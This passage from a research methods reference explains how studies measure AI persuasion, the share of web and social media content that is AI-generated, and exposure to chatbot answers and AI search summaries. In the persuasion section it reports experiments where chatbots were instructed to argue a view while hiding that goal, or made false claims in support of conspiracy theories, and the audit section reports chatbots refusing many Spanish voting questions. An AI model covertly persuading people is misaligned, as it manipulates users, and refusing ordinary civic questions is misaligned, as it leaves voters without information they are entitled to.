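People who report bias may also be guessing. About 11% of people reported bias on the search page, and the books they named were sponsored hardly more often than chance would predict. Reports of bias were only 4 percentage points more common with subtle persuasion than with the neutral chatbot, a gap that could be due to chance. Still, some people did notice the subtle persuasion, since those who reported bias usually named the sponsored books. A proper count of false alarms would have required another group with no promotion at all.

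The same problem arises when people judge whether news is true or false. A person who calls everything false will catch every falsehood. Researchers therefore separate suspicion from discrimination, which is the ability to tell true from false:

discrimination = share of false items called false − share of true items called false

Suppose someone calls 60% of false headlines and 20% of true ones false. After a training video, the figures are 70% and 30%. The person now catches more falsehoods, but discrimination, the gap between the two shares, is still 40 points, so the video has only made them more suspicious. Signal detection analysis makes the same comparison after converting the shares to a scale based on the normal distribution. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues used it to test videos explaining how people can create political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney.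 Participants who watched the videos called more news false but were no better at telling true from false.

Ratings of the AI's fairness cannot replace a detection test. In the first conspiracy experiment, 26.5% of claims by the chatbot arguing for conspiracy theories were false, compared with 11.8% of claims by the chatbot arguing against them, yet participants rated the two as about equally unbiased.

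### Labels and warnings

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The policies covered 60 issues on which AI had been especially persuasive in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

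The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The effect was only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its goal.

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI. Afterwards, 97.8% of the people who had seen the label said they remembered seeing one, but so did 29.5% of the people who had not. The researchers needed a control group to know how much of this recall was guesswork.

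The measured effect clearly fell when participants were shown the instructions, but we can't tell from the experiment which part of the disclosure mattered. The disclosure also made the purpose of the study obvious, and some participants may have played down a real change of mind to avoid looking gullible. It is unclear why the disclosure worked better than the warning and labels in the book experiment. One possible reason is that people already have political views, but know little about an unfamiliar book beyond what the chatbot tells them.

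A warning can help protect people from AI persuasion even if it does not disclose a particular chatbot's aim. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference.

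The 48% is an average of the percentage reductions across topics, and averaging in points gives a smaller effect. On average, the warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 2.1 points, compared with an estimated shift of 8.4 points in the control groups, which would be a reduction of about a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.4-point estimate is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3), so the evidence that warnings help is stronger than the evidence that they halve the effect.

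Warnings can also make people less receptive to accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue against economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told it to remain truthful and argue for the consensus among academic economists. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of participants who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

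Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI after their warning, which suggests the warning had a narrower effect. But they did not test it on a chatbot that was correcting a mistake. A better test would randomly assign both whether people see the warning and whether the chatbot is honest. A good warning should reduce the dishonest chatbot's influence much more than the honest one's.

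### Side effects on trust and news reading

Learning how hard it is to spot AI-generated content can also change where people get their news. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment, reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, that randomly gave 17,199 readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung one of two picture quizzes. Readers had to either pick the AI-generated image in each pair or say where the pictures were taken.

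People got 28% of the AI questions right. Each question had four possible answers ("left", "right", "both" and "none"), so random guessing would have given 25%. With only "left" and "right", guessing would have given 50%, so scores from quizzes with different numbers of answers are hard to compare.

The AI quiz increased concern about misinformation by 0.3 SD and lowered trust in news by 0.1 SD, including trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung. Yet people who took it visited the newspaper's site more and were more likely to keep subscribing, effects that a survey of trust alone would have missed. Among the roughly 6,000 readers whose activity the researchers could track, daily visits rose by 2.5% in the first three days compared with the control group. The difference was no longer distinguishable from zero after the fifth day. Five months later, the share who still subscribed was about 1 percentage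 point higher than in the control group, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers turn to reliable outlets when other sources become less trustworthy. But the AI quiz was also much harder than the other one, and failing a hard quiz may have effects of its own. About 94% of the quiz-takers were already subscribers, so the result may not apply to people with no attachment to a newspaper. In a February 2026 follow-up survey of a different sample, the researchers found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust.

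The effect may also reverse when people suspect the newspaper's own pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Demand for the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed their image was AI-generated, even when it was real. The researchers randomised the images, not the beliefs, so part of this gap may exist because people who already disliked the outlet were quicker to suspect its pictures.

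## Estimating how much online content is AI-generated

In 2026, two research teams used the same web archive to estimate how much of the web is AI-generated. In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages they sampled from July. But in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the share in August at about 24%.

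Both figures measure prevalence, not exposure. To estimate prevalence, researchers choose a set of pages to sample from, decide what counts as AI-generated, classify each sampled page, correct for classification errors, and weight the results to represent the whole set.

### Choosing pages and deciding what counts

Both teams sampled Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. It misses apps, pages behind logins and sites that block crawlers, so it leaves out much of social media.

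Pew drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots. Visokay and colleagues drew an average of 72,000 pages, in all languages, from each of 71 snapshots. They stripped menus and other boilerplate, then kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. About 42% of the archive's pages have less text than that.

Both teams counted a page as AI-generated if AI had written it or substantially edited it, though what counts as substantial editing depends on the detector. Both used Open Pangram, an openly available model trained to recognise AI text. Pew flagged any page that scored at least 0.2 on the model's scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), a cut-off chosen to match the results of its developer's commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues chose cut-offs at which the model wrongly flagged 1% of human-written test texts.

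They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models, on pages containing English. On a set of texts co-written by people and AI, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars only 34%. A study that relied on Binoculars would miss most co-written text, even if its definition of AI-generated content included such text.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

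A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts it classifies correctly, and its specificity is the share of human-written texts it classifies correctly. The pages it flags are a mixture of correct and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

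Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99% flags 100 of 1,000 pages. The true share is 0.09 ÷ 0.59, or about 15%. The detector caught about 92 of the 153 AI pages and wrongly flagged about 8 of the 847 human ones. The raw 10% was too low because the detector missed far more AI pages than it wrongly flagged human ones.

The next table keeps the sensitivity at 60% and varies the specificity.

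| Flagged share | True share if specificity is 99% | If 98% | If 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7% | 0% | Below zero |
| 10% | 15.3% | 13.8% | 12.3% |
| 30% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 47.4% |

One point of specificity hardly matters when the detector flags 30% of pages, but it can wipe out the whole estimate when the detector flags 2%. If nearly all pages are human-written, even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. (A result below zero means that the assumed specificity is too low for those pages, or that the sample is too small.)

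Bestvater and colleagues face this problem with university and government sites. In early 2026, the detector flagged about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov domains, or roughly 16 .edu pages and 5 .gov pages. It also flagged 0.2% to 0.6% of such pages from before ChatGPT came out. So some of the flagged pages are probably false alarms, and the sample is too small to show how much AI use on these sites has grown.

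To estimate specificity, Visokay and colleagues ran the detectors on snapshots from before 2022. They assumed that people had written nearly all of those pages, so almost every flag had to be a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the old English pages, although its cut-off had produced only 1% false alarms on test texts. It flagged 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. Mixed pages make up a quarter of all pages, so without a correction, false alarms on them alone would add around 6 percentage points to the overall estimate. The mistakes clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates sometimes trigger the detector.

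Sensitivity is harder to estimate because nobody knows which of today's pages are AI-generated, so researchers have to use test texts of known origin. Open Pangram caught 90% of fully AI-generated English test texts when the test included texts resembling its training data, but 73% when it did not. Using the higher figure would have made the prevalence estimate about a fifth too low. In other languages the detector caught only 36%, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the tests covered. The estimate that 17% of non-English pages are AI-generated is therefore much less certain than the English one.

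Error rates can also change over time. After 2022, a rise in flagged pages could come from more AI text or more false alarms, and the two are hard to separate because no recent set of pages is reliably human-written. Visokay and colleagues let the error rates change once, at the start of 2022, and estimated an AI-generated share of 23.6% for August 2026. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, was 22.9% to 24.4%. Holding the error rates fixed gave 27.7%, but that model fitted the data much worse.

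A smaller pilot allowed specificity to drift continuously and produced estimates from 9% to 22%, depending on the amount of drift allowed. The pilot data could not show which model was better. The low end would require human writing to look more and more like AI text to the detector. That could happen to some extent as people pick up chatbots' writing habits, but probably not on that scale. Still, the narrow published interval does not include this uncertainty.

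### Why one archive gives both 10% and 24%

The difference in languages makes the gap harder to explain. Pew sampled only English-language pages, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages are AI-generated, or about 28% if pages that mix English with another language are included. For English pages, the gap is therefore between Pew's 10% and about 30%.

Weighting explains little of this, because both results describe the average page. Pew's simple random sample represents all pages without weights. Visokay and colleagues sampled extra pages from well-linked sites to study them separately, then weighted each group back to its real share of pages.

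Pew Research Center did not correct its estimate for detector errors, and doing so would probably change it by a few points. Pew reports that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which implies a specificity of about 99%. If the model catches 72% of AI text, as it did in one of the tests by Visokay and colleagues, correcting for both kinds of error raises Pew's 10% to about 13%. For the corrected estimate to reach 30%, the model would have to miss about 70% of AI text.

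The exclusion of short pages probably matters most. The 500-character rule removes 42% of pages in the archive as a whole. If it removes the same share of English pages, and the detector would have flagged none of them, then 28% to 33% of the remaining pages equals 16% to 19% of all English pages. Visokay and colleagues themselves estimate that, without text extraction, the detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. Pew's 10% lies below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it.

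The rest of the gap may come from how the two teams used the detector. Pew ran it on all the text on a page, including menus, which can dilute an AI-written paragraph. Pew's cut-off also seems to have been stricter in practice, since the same model flagged a larger share of old pages in English in the other study, even on obscure sites (2.7%). At recent growth rates, the month between the snapshots accounts for less than one percentage point. Running both procedures on the same pages would show how much each choice contributes.

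The figure of about 30% is the more relevant estimate of how much of the web's readable English text involves AI. Pew's 10% is based partly on pages with hardly any text, for which the question barely makes sense.

### New pages and existing pages

Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in 10% of all pages in the July snapshot, but in 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The overall share is lower because any snapshot of the web contains many pages older than ChatGPT. For example, if 700 of 1,000 pages predate ChatGPT and AI wrote 35% of the other 300, AI wrote 105 pages, or 10.5% of the total. Even if the share among new pages stays at 35%, the overall share can keep rising for years as new pages make up more of the web.

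Only 10% to 15% of the pages carried a publication date in their code. Blog posts and news articles are more likely to have one than a shop's product pages, so the 35% figure may not apply to new pages in general.

For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled web addresses by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, so they did not need publication dates. They tested the oldest saved copy of each and found that by mid-2025, about 35% of new English-language websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew cites this as broadly in line with its own 35%, but the match is weak confirmation because Pew's figure covers everything published since November 2022, while the other covers only the newest sites, measured a year earlier. They also tested only the longest paragraph on each page and excluded pages where that paragraph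 had fewer than 100 words.

The two approaches also treat rewritten pages differently. If a hotel published its website in 2015 and had a chatbot rewrite it in 2026, the oldest copy is human-written but the current one is AI-written. Visokay and colleagues test the current copy, so their figure rises when owners update old pages with AI. That figure grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

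### Well-linked and obscure sites

Visokay and colleagues also grouped sites by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other sites link to a site and how well-linked those sites are. The top group contains about 900 sites, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. An estimated 11.6% of their pages contain AI text. In the bottom group, which holds 90% of all sites, the estimate is 27.5%. Typical sites in the lower groups include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

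Language, type of domain and page length do not explain the difference between the groups. With the same mix of pages in every group, the figures would be 11.1% in the top group and 26.7% in the bottom one. Detector errors don't explain the difference either. Among English pages from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9% in the top group and 2.7% in the bottom one, so uncorrected figures would understate the difference.

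Site age is a likely cause of the difference, though the study does not establish one. Sites collect links over many years, so well-linked sites tend to be older and to hold more pages from before ChatGPT. Well-linked sites are also more likely to employ writers and editors, while a roofing contractor without a copywriter gains more from a chatbot. Sites mass-produced to catch search traffic also start out with few links. Comparing only pages published in the same month would show how much of the difference is due to age.

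The two least-linked groups account for 79% of the growth in AI text since late 2021, but they also hold 71% of the pages. The share of AI text rose by an average of 24 percentage points in these two groups and 16 in the others.

### Comments on Reddit

The web estimates are of almost no use for social media, where posts are often too short for detectors. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) studied 51 large Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024. They kept only texts of at least 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), which left 9 million of 38 million comments. They counted a comment as AI-generated only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 99%.

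By this strict standard, AI comments were rare in most forums. The highest monthly shares were 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023 and 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice in July 2023. In r/politics, the share never exceeded 1.3%. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimated prevalence, so these figures are more useful for comparing forums than for estimating how much AI text Reddit contains.

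Even comparisons between forums can mislead if false alarms are more common in some than in others. The detector flagged comments in r/teenagers before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues found that these comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and they suspect that early text generators wrote them. But teenagers repeatedly pasting the same phrase could also trigger a detector that relies on predictable wording. Subtracting each forum's rate from before ChatGPT would have removed much of this problem. The data also stop in December 2024, so they are a poor guide to Reddit today.

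### Videos on TikTok and Instagram

Researchers often have to classify videos by hand. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a report by the research group AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) judged that no automatic detector could handle the blurry and heavily edited clips common on social media. In June 2025 they searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland, and two people independently coded the top 30 results for each search. The coders could not see AI labels, and after some practice they disagreed on about 4% of items.

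About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery (183 of 720 in the first round and 161 of 690 in the second). The share was far lower on Instagram, where the report's text gives about 4.9% but its country totals add up to 19 of 690 results, or 2.8%.

Coders can agree and still be wrong, because a convincing fake can fool both of them. Without test videos of known origin, researchers cannot estimate the coders' sensitivity and specificity for the correction formula. As video generators improve, hand-coding will probably miss more AI-generated videos.

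The one-quarter figure is also not an estimate for TikTok as a whole. AI imagery made up 18% to 40% of results for #history and its translations, depending on the country and date, but only 3% to 17% for #health. Stanusch and colleagues chose some of the topics because related AI images, such as the "Balenciaga Pope" meme, had already gone viral. This choice probably raised the average. Translating a hashtag can also change the result. The Spanish word for pope, "papa", also returned videos about fatherhood, and Spain had much less AI content under this topic than Poland.

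The researchers used newly created accounts, which have no viewing history to affect the results. This makes searches in different countries easier to compare, but few people use TikTok with a blank history. Search results would probably include more AI videos for people who regularly watch them and fewer for people who skip them. The top 30 results also reflect what TikTok's search ranks highly, which can differ from what people upload.

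In a second study, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted AI-generated videos almost exclusively, often with partly automated production. These accounts published 43,798 posts between mid-August and mid-September 2025, and one posted 70 times in a single day. The researchers found the accounts by looking through TikTok's "For You" feed rather than by randomly sampling all accounts, so the study shows how such accounts behave but not what share of TikTok's accounts or videos they represent.

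### Counting AI labels

Counting posts that carry an AI label is the easiest way to measure prevalence, but it misses much of the AI content. In the June audit, 58% of the AI videos on TikTok had no label or other disclosure in the first round, and 41% had none in the second. On Instagram, only 3 of 13 different AI posts had a label, and the website did not display labels at all. On TikTok, only 17% of videos that mixed AI and real footage had a label, compared with 53% of fully AI-generated videos, so a count of labels would miss mixed videos more often.

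The people who posted the videos added nearly all the labels. In the June audit, TikTok had added only one of the labels. Among the posts by automated accounts, 55% had no label and 1.38% had TikTok's own label.

TikTok has reported 1.3 billion videos with AI labels. If all TikTok creators labelled 45% of their AI videos, as the automated accounts did, the actual number of AI videos would be about 2.9 billion. But these accounts are unusual, and other creators may label more or less often. Estimating prevalence would also require the total number of videos on TikTok.

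Both audits could check labels only on videos that the researchers recognised as AI-generated. If the most realistic videos also go unlabelled most often, the true labelling rate is lower than the researchers found. A more direct test is to upload videos known to be AI-generated and see which ones the platform labels.

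## Measuring how often people meet AI answers and AI content

Researchers measure exposure by sampling people and their activity rather than web pages. They use surveys, AI companies' logs of chatbot conversations, and browsing panels, which log the pages volunteers visit. Panels mostly miss phone apps, a company's logs cover only its own product, and survey respondents forget encounters with AI or never notice them.

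### Browsing panels

For *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Pew Research Center bought the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults, covering about 2.5 million page visits. That month, 58% of the adults made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, and 13% visited the website of a chatbot or another generative AI tool.

The 58% is the share of people who got at least one summary. Only 18% of the searches produced one, but most people search often enough to see at least one. The 58% is out of all 900 people, including those who made no Google searches on a tracked device. Of the 647 who made any, roughly 80% got a summary.

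The panel software recorded web addresses and times, not what was on the screen, so Pew had a contractor run every Google search again in April and checked whether a summary appeared. Google may have shown a summary in March but not in April, or the reverse. *SearchLog* (2026) describes a browser extension that avoids this problem by saving the results page, including any summary, though its developers designed it for laboratory studies.

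The panel started with a random sample of US addresses, but members had to consent to each later step, including installing a tracking app. Of the 1,254 who answered a 2023 survey, 1,102 were still active in March 2025, 992 agreed to share their individual records, and 900 used a tracked device that month, according to Pew Research Center. People who value their privacy are probably underrepresented, even after weighting.

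The records also leave out apps, most work devices, pages behind a login and personalised feeds such as TikTok's "For You" page. In an August 2024 survey, a third of US adults said they had used a chatbot, compared with 13% in the panel. The missing apps probably explain part of the gap, although the survey also asked about any past use, while the panel covered only one month.

Pew found that 93% of the panel visited a page that mentioned AI, but this doesn't measure how much AI-written text people read. The figure includes human-written articles about OpenAI and omits AI-written pages that don't mention AI, such as recipes. Running an AI-text detector on the visited pages, and counting each page once per visit, would come closer to measuring exposure.

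All these figures are early, and a follow-up by Pew researchers, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), uses the same month of data. More recent audits can't replace that data. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that Google produced summaries for 97% of 499 English queries, but those were test queries rather than a sample of what people search for. The Chinese search engine Baidu produced them for 82% of Chinese queries and 4% of English ones, so the choice of queries can greatly change the result. The share of everyday searches with a summary is probably well above 18% by now, but measuring the increase would require a new panel.

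### Clicks with and without a summary

The same records show what people did after each search. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

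Some of Pew's counting rules are rough. Pew counted a click if the next page someone visited matched a link in the search results it collected in April. If Google had replaced the link by then, Pew counted a real click as a visit to an unrelated site, so the true click rates may be higher on both kinds of page. Pew also counted a session as ended if someone left the browser for five seconds, perhaps to answer a text message.

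How often Google shows a summary also depends on the search. It showed one for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of one- or two-word searches. A summary may be enough for someone who asks how long to boil an egg, but not for someone who types "facebook" to get a link to the site.

Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the form of the query and each person's habits. For a short keyword search, the odds of a click (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) were about half as high when a summary appeared. For a ten-word question, their model implies odds only about a fifth lower, though this estimate is imprecise. Summaries therefore seem to make less difference to clicks on longer questions, the searches that most often produce them. Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim, because people who enter similar queries can want different things.

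### Company usage logs

A browsing panel can show that someone opened a chatbot's website, but not what they discussed there. The companies that run the chatbots have the conversations. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic reported on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 2% of those election conversations, or 0.01% of US conversations, asked whom or what to vote for.

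Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a system for studying Claude conversations without any person reading them. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and percentages. This protects users' privacy but makes mistakes hard to catch. When outside researchers tried the system in spring 2026, they first tested their questions on a public set of conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

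Such mistakes matter most for rare requests, just as a detector's false alarms matter most when nearly all pages are human-written. If Claude wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary conversations as a request for voting advice, those errors alone would produce a figure of 0.01%. The count is also small. Even if all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.01% would be about 25, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 37.

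The definition of politics can change the result tenfold. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026, found that about 0.5% of US conversations were primarily about politics. It used a narrower category of politics than Anthropic, whose 5.75% figure includes any conversation that touched on the subject. Anthropic's figure for elections, 0.51%, is close to the Free Systems figure only by coincidence.

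Timing matters about as much. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. A general election has a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. The share concerning elections or voting was about ten times as high as in the week Anthropic had analysed before the election.

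Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot changed opinions much more on a ballot measure than on Trump and Harris. People may therefore rarely ask for advice overall, but do so mostly in the contests where the answers influence them most.

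Figures for other chatbots mostly come from conversations that users allowed researchers to collect or made public themselves. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used language models to classify 4.3 million such conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9%. About three-quarters of the conversations came from free ChatGPT services whose users had agreed to share their data. The rest came from a site for comparing models and from public links to conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Zu's definition of politics is broad enough to include a complaint to a government agency, so the result is more comparable to Anthropic's 5.75% figure than to its 0.51% figure. The share varied several-fold between platforms, and none of the three datasets is a random sample of chatbot users.

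### Surveys

A survey can cover every AI product at once, including phone apps. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that in February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure. The 60% and the panel's 58% measure different things. Pew asked whether people ever read the summaries, on any device and any search engine. The panel figure counts people who were shown a summary during one month of Google searches, even if they scrolled past it.

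People can also read AI-written text without realising it. Amazon shows AI-written summaries of customer reviews, and 63% of Pew's panel visited its site in March 2025. Probably few of those visitors would mention the summaries if asked whether they had used AI that month.

Survey questions about news are especially hard to interpret. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey, 7% of Americans said they got news from chatbots. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed 53 regular chatbot users in the US and India for *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). Only one American regularly asked a chatbot for the latest headlines, but others used chatbots for background on a story or to decide how to respond to it. One American used two chatbots and law firms' websites to work out people's rights when immigration agents were active nearby. Some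 people would call that news and others legal information, so a question about "news" probably misses much of the use that could affect political views.

The interviewers asked people to share their screens and go through past conversations, which relies less on memory than a questionnaire does. But interviews with 53 selected users cannot measure how common any of these habits are.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that 32% of chatbot users had used one to find information directly relevant to their vote. They made up 13% of all eligible voters, which implies that about 41% of eligible voters used chatbots (13 ÷ 32). Both percentages describe the same people, so a report that gives either one without saying what it is a share of can badly mislead readers.

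Before the 2026 US midterms, the polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults and found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). These figures combine past use with planned use, and some people will have changed their plans.

### From shares of conversations to shares of people

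How can 21% of adults use AI to learn about an election when only 0.51% of Claude conversations concern elections? Most people who use a chatbot to follow an election also use it for many other things. If researchers know how many conversations people have, they can convert one share into the other:

share of users who asked = share of conversations × conversations per user ÷ election conversations per person who asked

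Suppose 1,000 people each have 40 conversations with a chatbot in the two months before an election. If 0.5% of those 40,000 conversations are about the election, that makes 200 conversations. The number of people who had them depends on how often each person asked about the election.

| Election conversations per person who asked | People who asked | Share of the 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20% |
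| 2 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | 2% |

Pew's panel contains an extreme example. Pages focused on AI, including chatbots' own websites, made up fewer than 0.05% of all visits, yet 49% of the panel visited at least one. (The visit count probably leaves out a lot of chatbot use. It comes to fewer than three visits for each person who made any, and a regular ChatGPT user could make that many in a day.)

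The same arithmetic does not reconcile the figures for voting advice. If 0.01% of the 40,000 conversations asked whom to vote for, that would be four conversations, from at most 0.4% of the users. In the AP-NORC survey, 10% of all adults had used or planned to use AI to decide. Even if such requests were ten times as common throughout the two months, they would come from at most 4% of users.

The wording of the survey question probably explains much of the rest. Someone who asks Claude where two candidates stand on rent control and then picks one has used AI to decide, but Anthropic would count that conversation as a request for information. The survey also covered other chatbots, and respondents may have included AI search summaries in their answers. Counting only direct requests for a recommendation would miss much of the influence AI could have on votes.

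### Heavy users

The formula uses averages, but some people use AI far more than others, so a sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users. Someone who has 200 conversations a month is 40 times as likely to appear in any given draw as someone who has five.

A log that reports only shares of conversations doesn't show how many users discussed a topic. Suppose 100 programmers each have 200 conversations a month and never mention politics, while 900 other people each have five, one of which is political. Only 3.7% of the conversations are political (900 of 24,500), although 90% of the users had one. If nine people instead had 100 political conversations each, nobody else had any, and the total stayed the same, the share would still be 3.7%, but fewer than 1% of the users would have had a political conversation.

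Averages from browsing panels can mislead in the same way. Members of Pew's panel averaged 14 searches that produced a summary, but 42% had none. Clicking habits vary even more. Under the model by Chapekis and colleagues, a typical person clicks a result in about 6% of basic searches without a summary. The rate is about 25% for someone one standard deviation more inclined to click, and about 1% for someone one standard deviation less inclined. The panel's average of 15% for pages without a summary therefore describes few of its members well.

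Heavy use also complicates the formula from the start of this reference, share reached × average effect on those reached, because someone who saw one AI answer and someone who saw 300 both count as "reached". An effect measured in a survey experiment with one conversation may be wrong for both of them, and researchers can't adjust it without knowing how often each person encountered the AI.

One way to find out is to ask users for their complete chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users on Prolific, who requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law, donated it and answered a survey. Such records let researchers count how many people discussed politics and how often, and compare their survey answers with their recorded use. But people willing to hand over every conversation may have less to hide than other users, or may use ChatGPT less for private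 matters. The heaviest 5% of users in a sample of 300 are also only 15 people, so estimates of what heavy users do depend on who volunteered.

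## Auditing what AI search and chatbots tell people

Researchers audit chatbots and AI search by sending them questions, saving the answers and scoring them. This lets them check whether the answers are right, which they can't learn from a survey that records only whether people asked a chatbot how to vote. Audits need no participants, so a small team can collect thousands of answers in a few days. The results depend on which questions the team asks, how it accesses the system and what it counts as a mistake.

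### Choosing the questions

AI companies rarely publish what their users ask, so auditors have to get their test questions elsewhere. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test by Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit that copied its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. People type these questions into a search box, but they may write to a chatbot differently.

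For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches from Google's public trending lists over 40 days and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. As in Pew's browsing panel, questions produced summaries far more often than other searches did (64.7% against 9.5%). These rates imply that only about 8% of the trending searches were questions. If half had been, the overall rate would have been about 37%.

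The wording of a query can also change what the summary contains. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared neutral searches with loaded ones that a believer might make, such as "15 minute city segregation". (A 15-minute city is an urban plan that conspiracy theorists regard as a scheme to control residents.) The loaded searches produced notably different summaries. Most debunked the theory, but 12.5% of the summaries on 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Google replied that AI Overviews match web content to the words in the query and that the vast majority are accurate. An audit needs loaded queries to catch this problem and neutral ones to avoid exaggerating what most people see.

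Auditors often choose hard cases. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected 2,400 answers from six models about voting in ten US states. It chose the states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were the subject of lawsuits. This is a good way to find errors, but the error rate is probably higher than a typical voter would see.

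### Place, language, account and repetition

Xu and colleagues ran every search from Virginia in a fresh browser, so their results cover only one location and, like the TikTok searches from new accounts, don't show how a person's past activity affects what they see. *AI and Elections* (States United Democracy Center, 2026) compared the free version of ChatGPT, Google's AI in a private window, and Google's AI in an account with a history of election-sceptic searches. It reports that the systems sent voters to their state's official election website in less than half of nearly 1,000 answers.

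An English-only audit can miss failures in other languages. In a test by Innovating for the Public Good, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Auditors should report these non-answers separately from wrong answers. Suppose one chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 14 wrong, while another declines 32 of them and gets 8 of the other 68 wrong. The second has a lower error rate on the questions it answers (12%, compared with 14%), but it gives only 60 correct answers, compared with 86.

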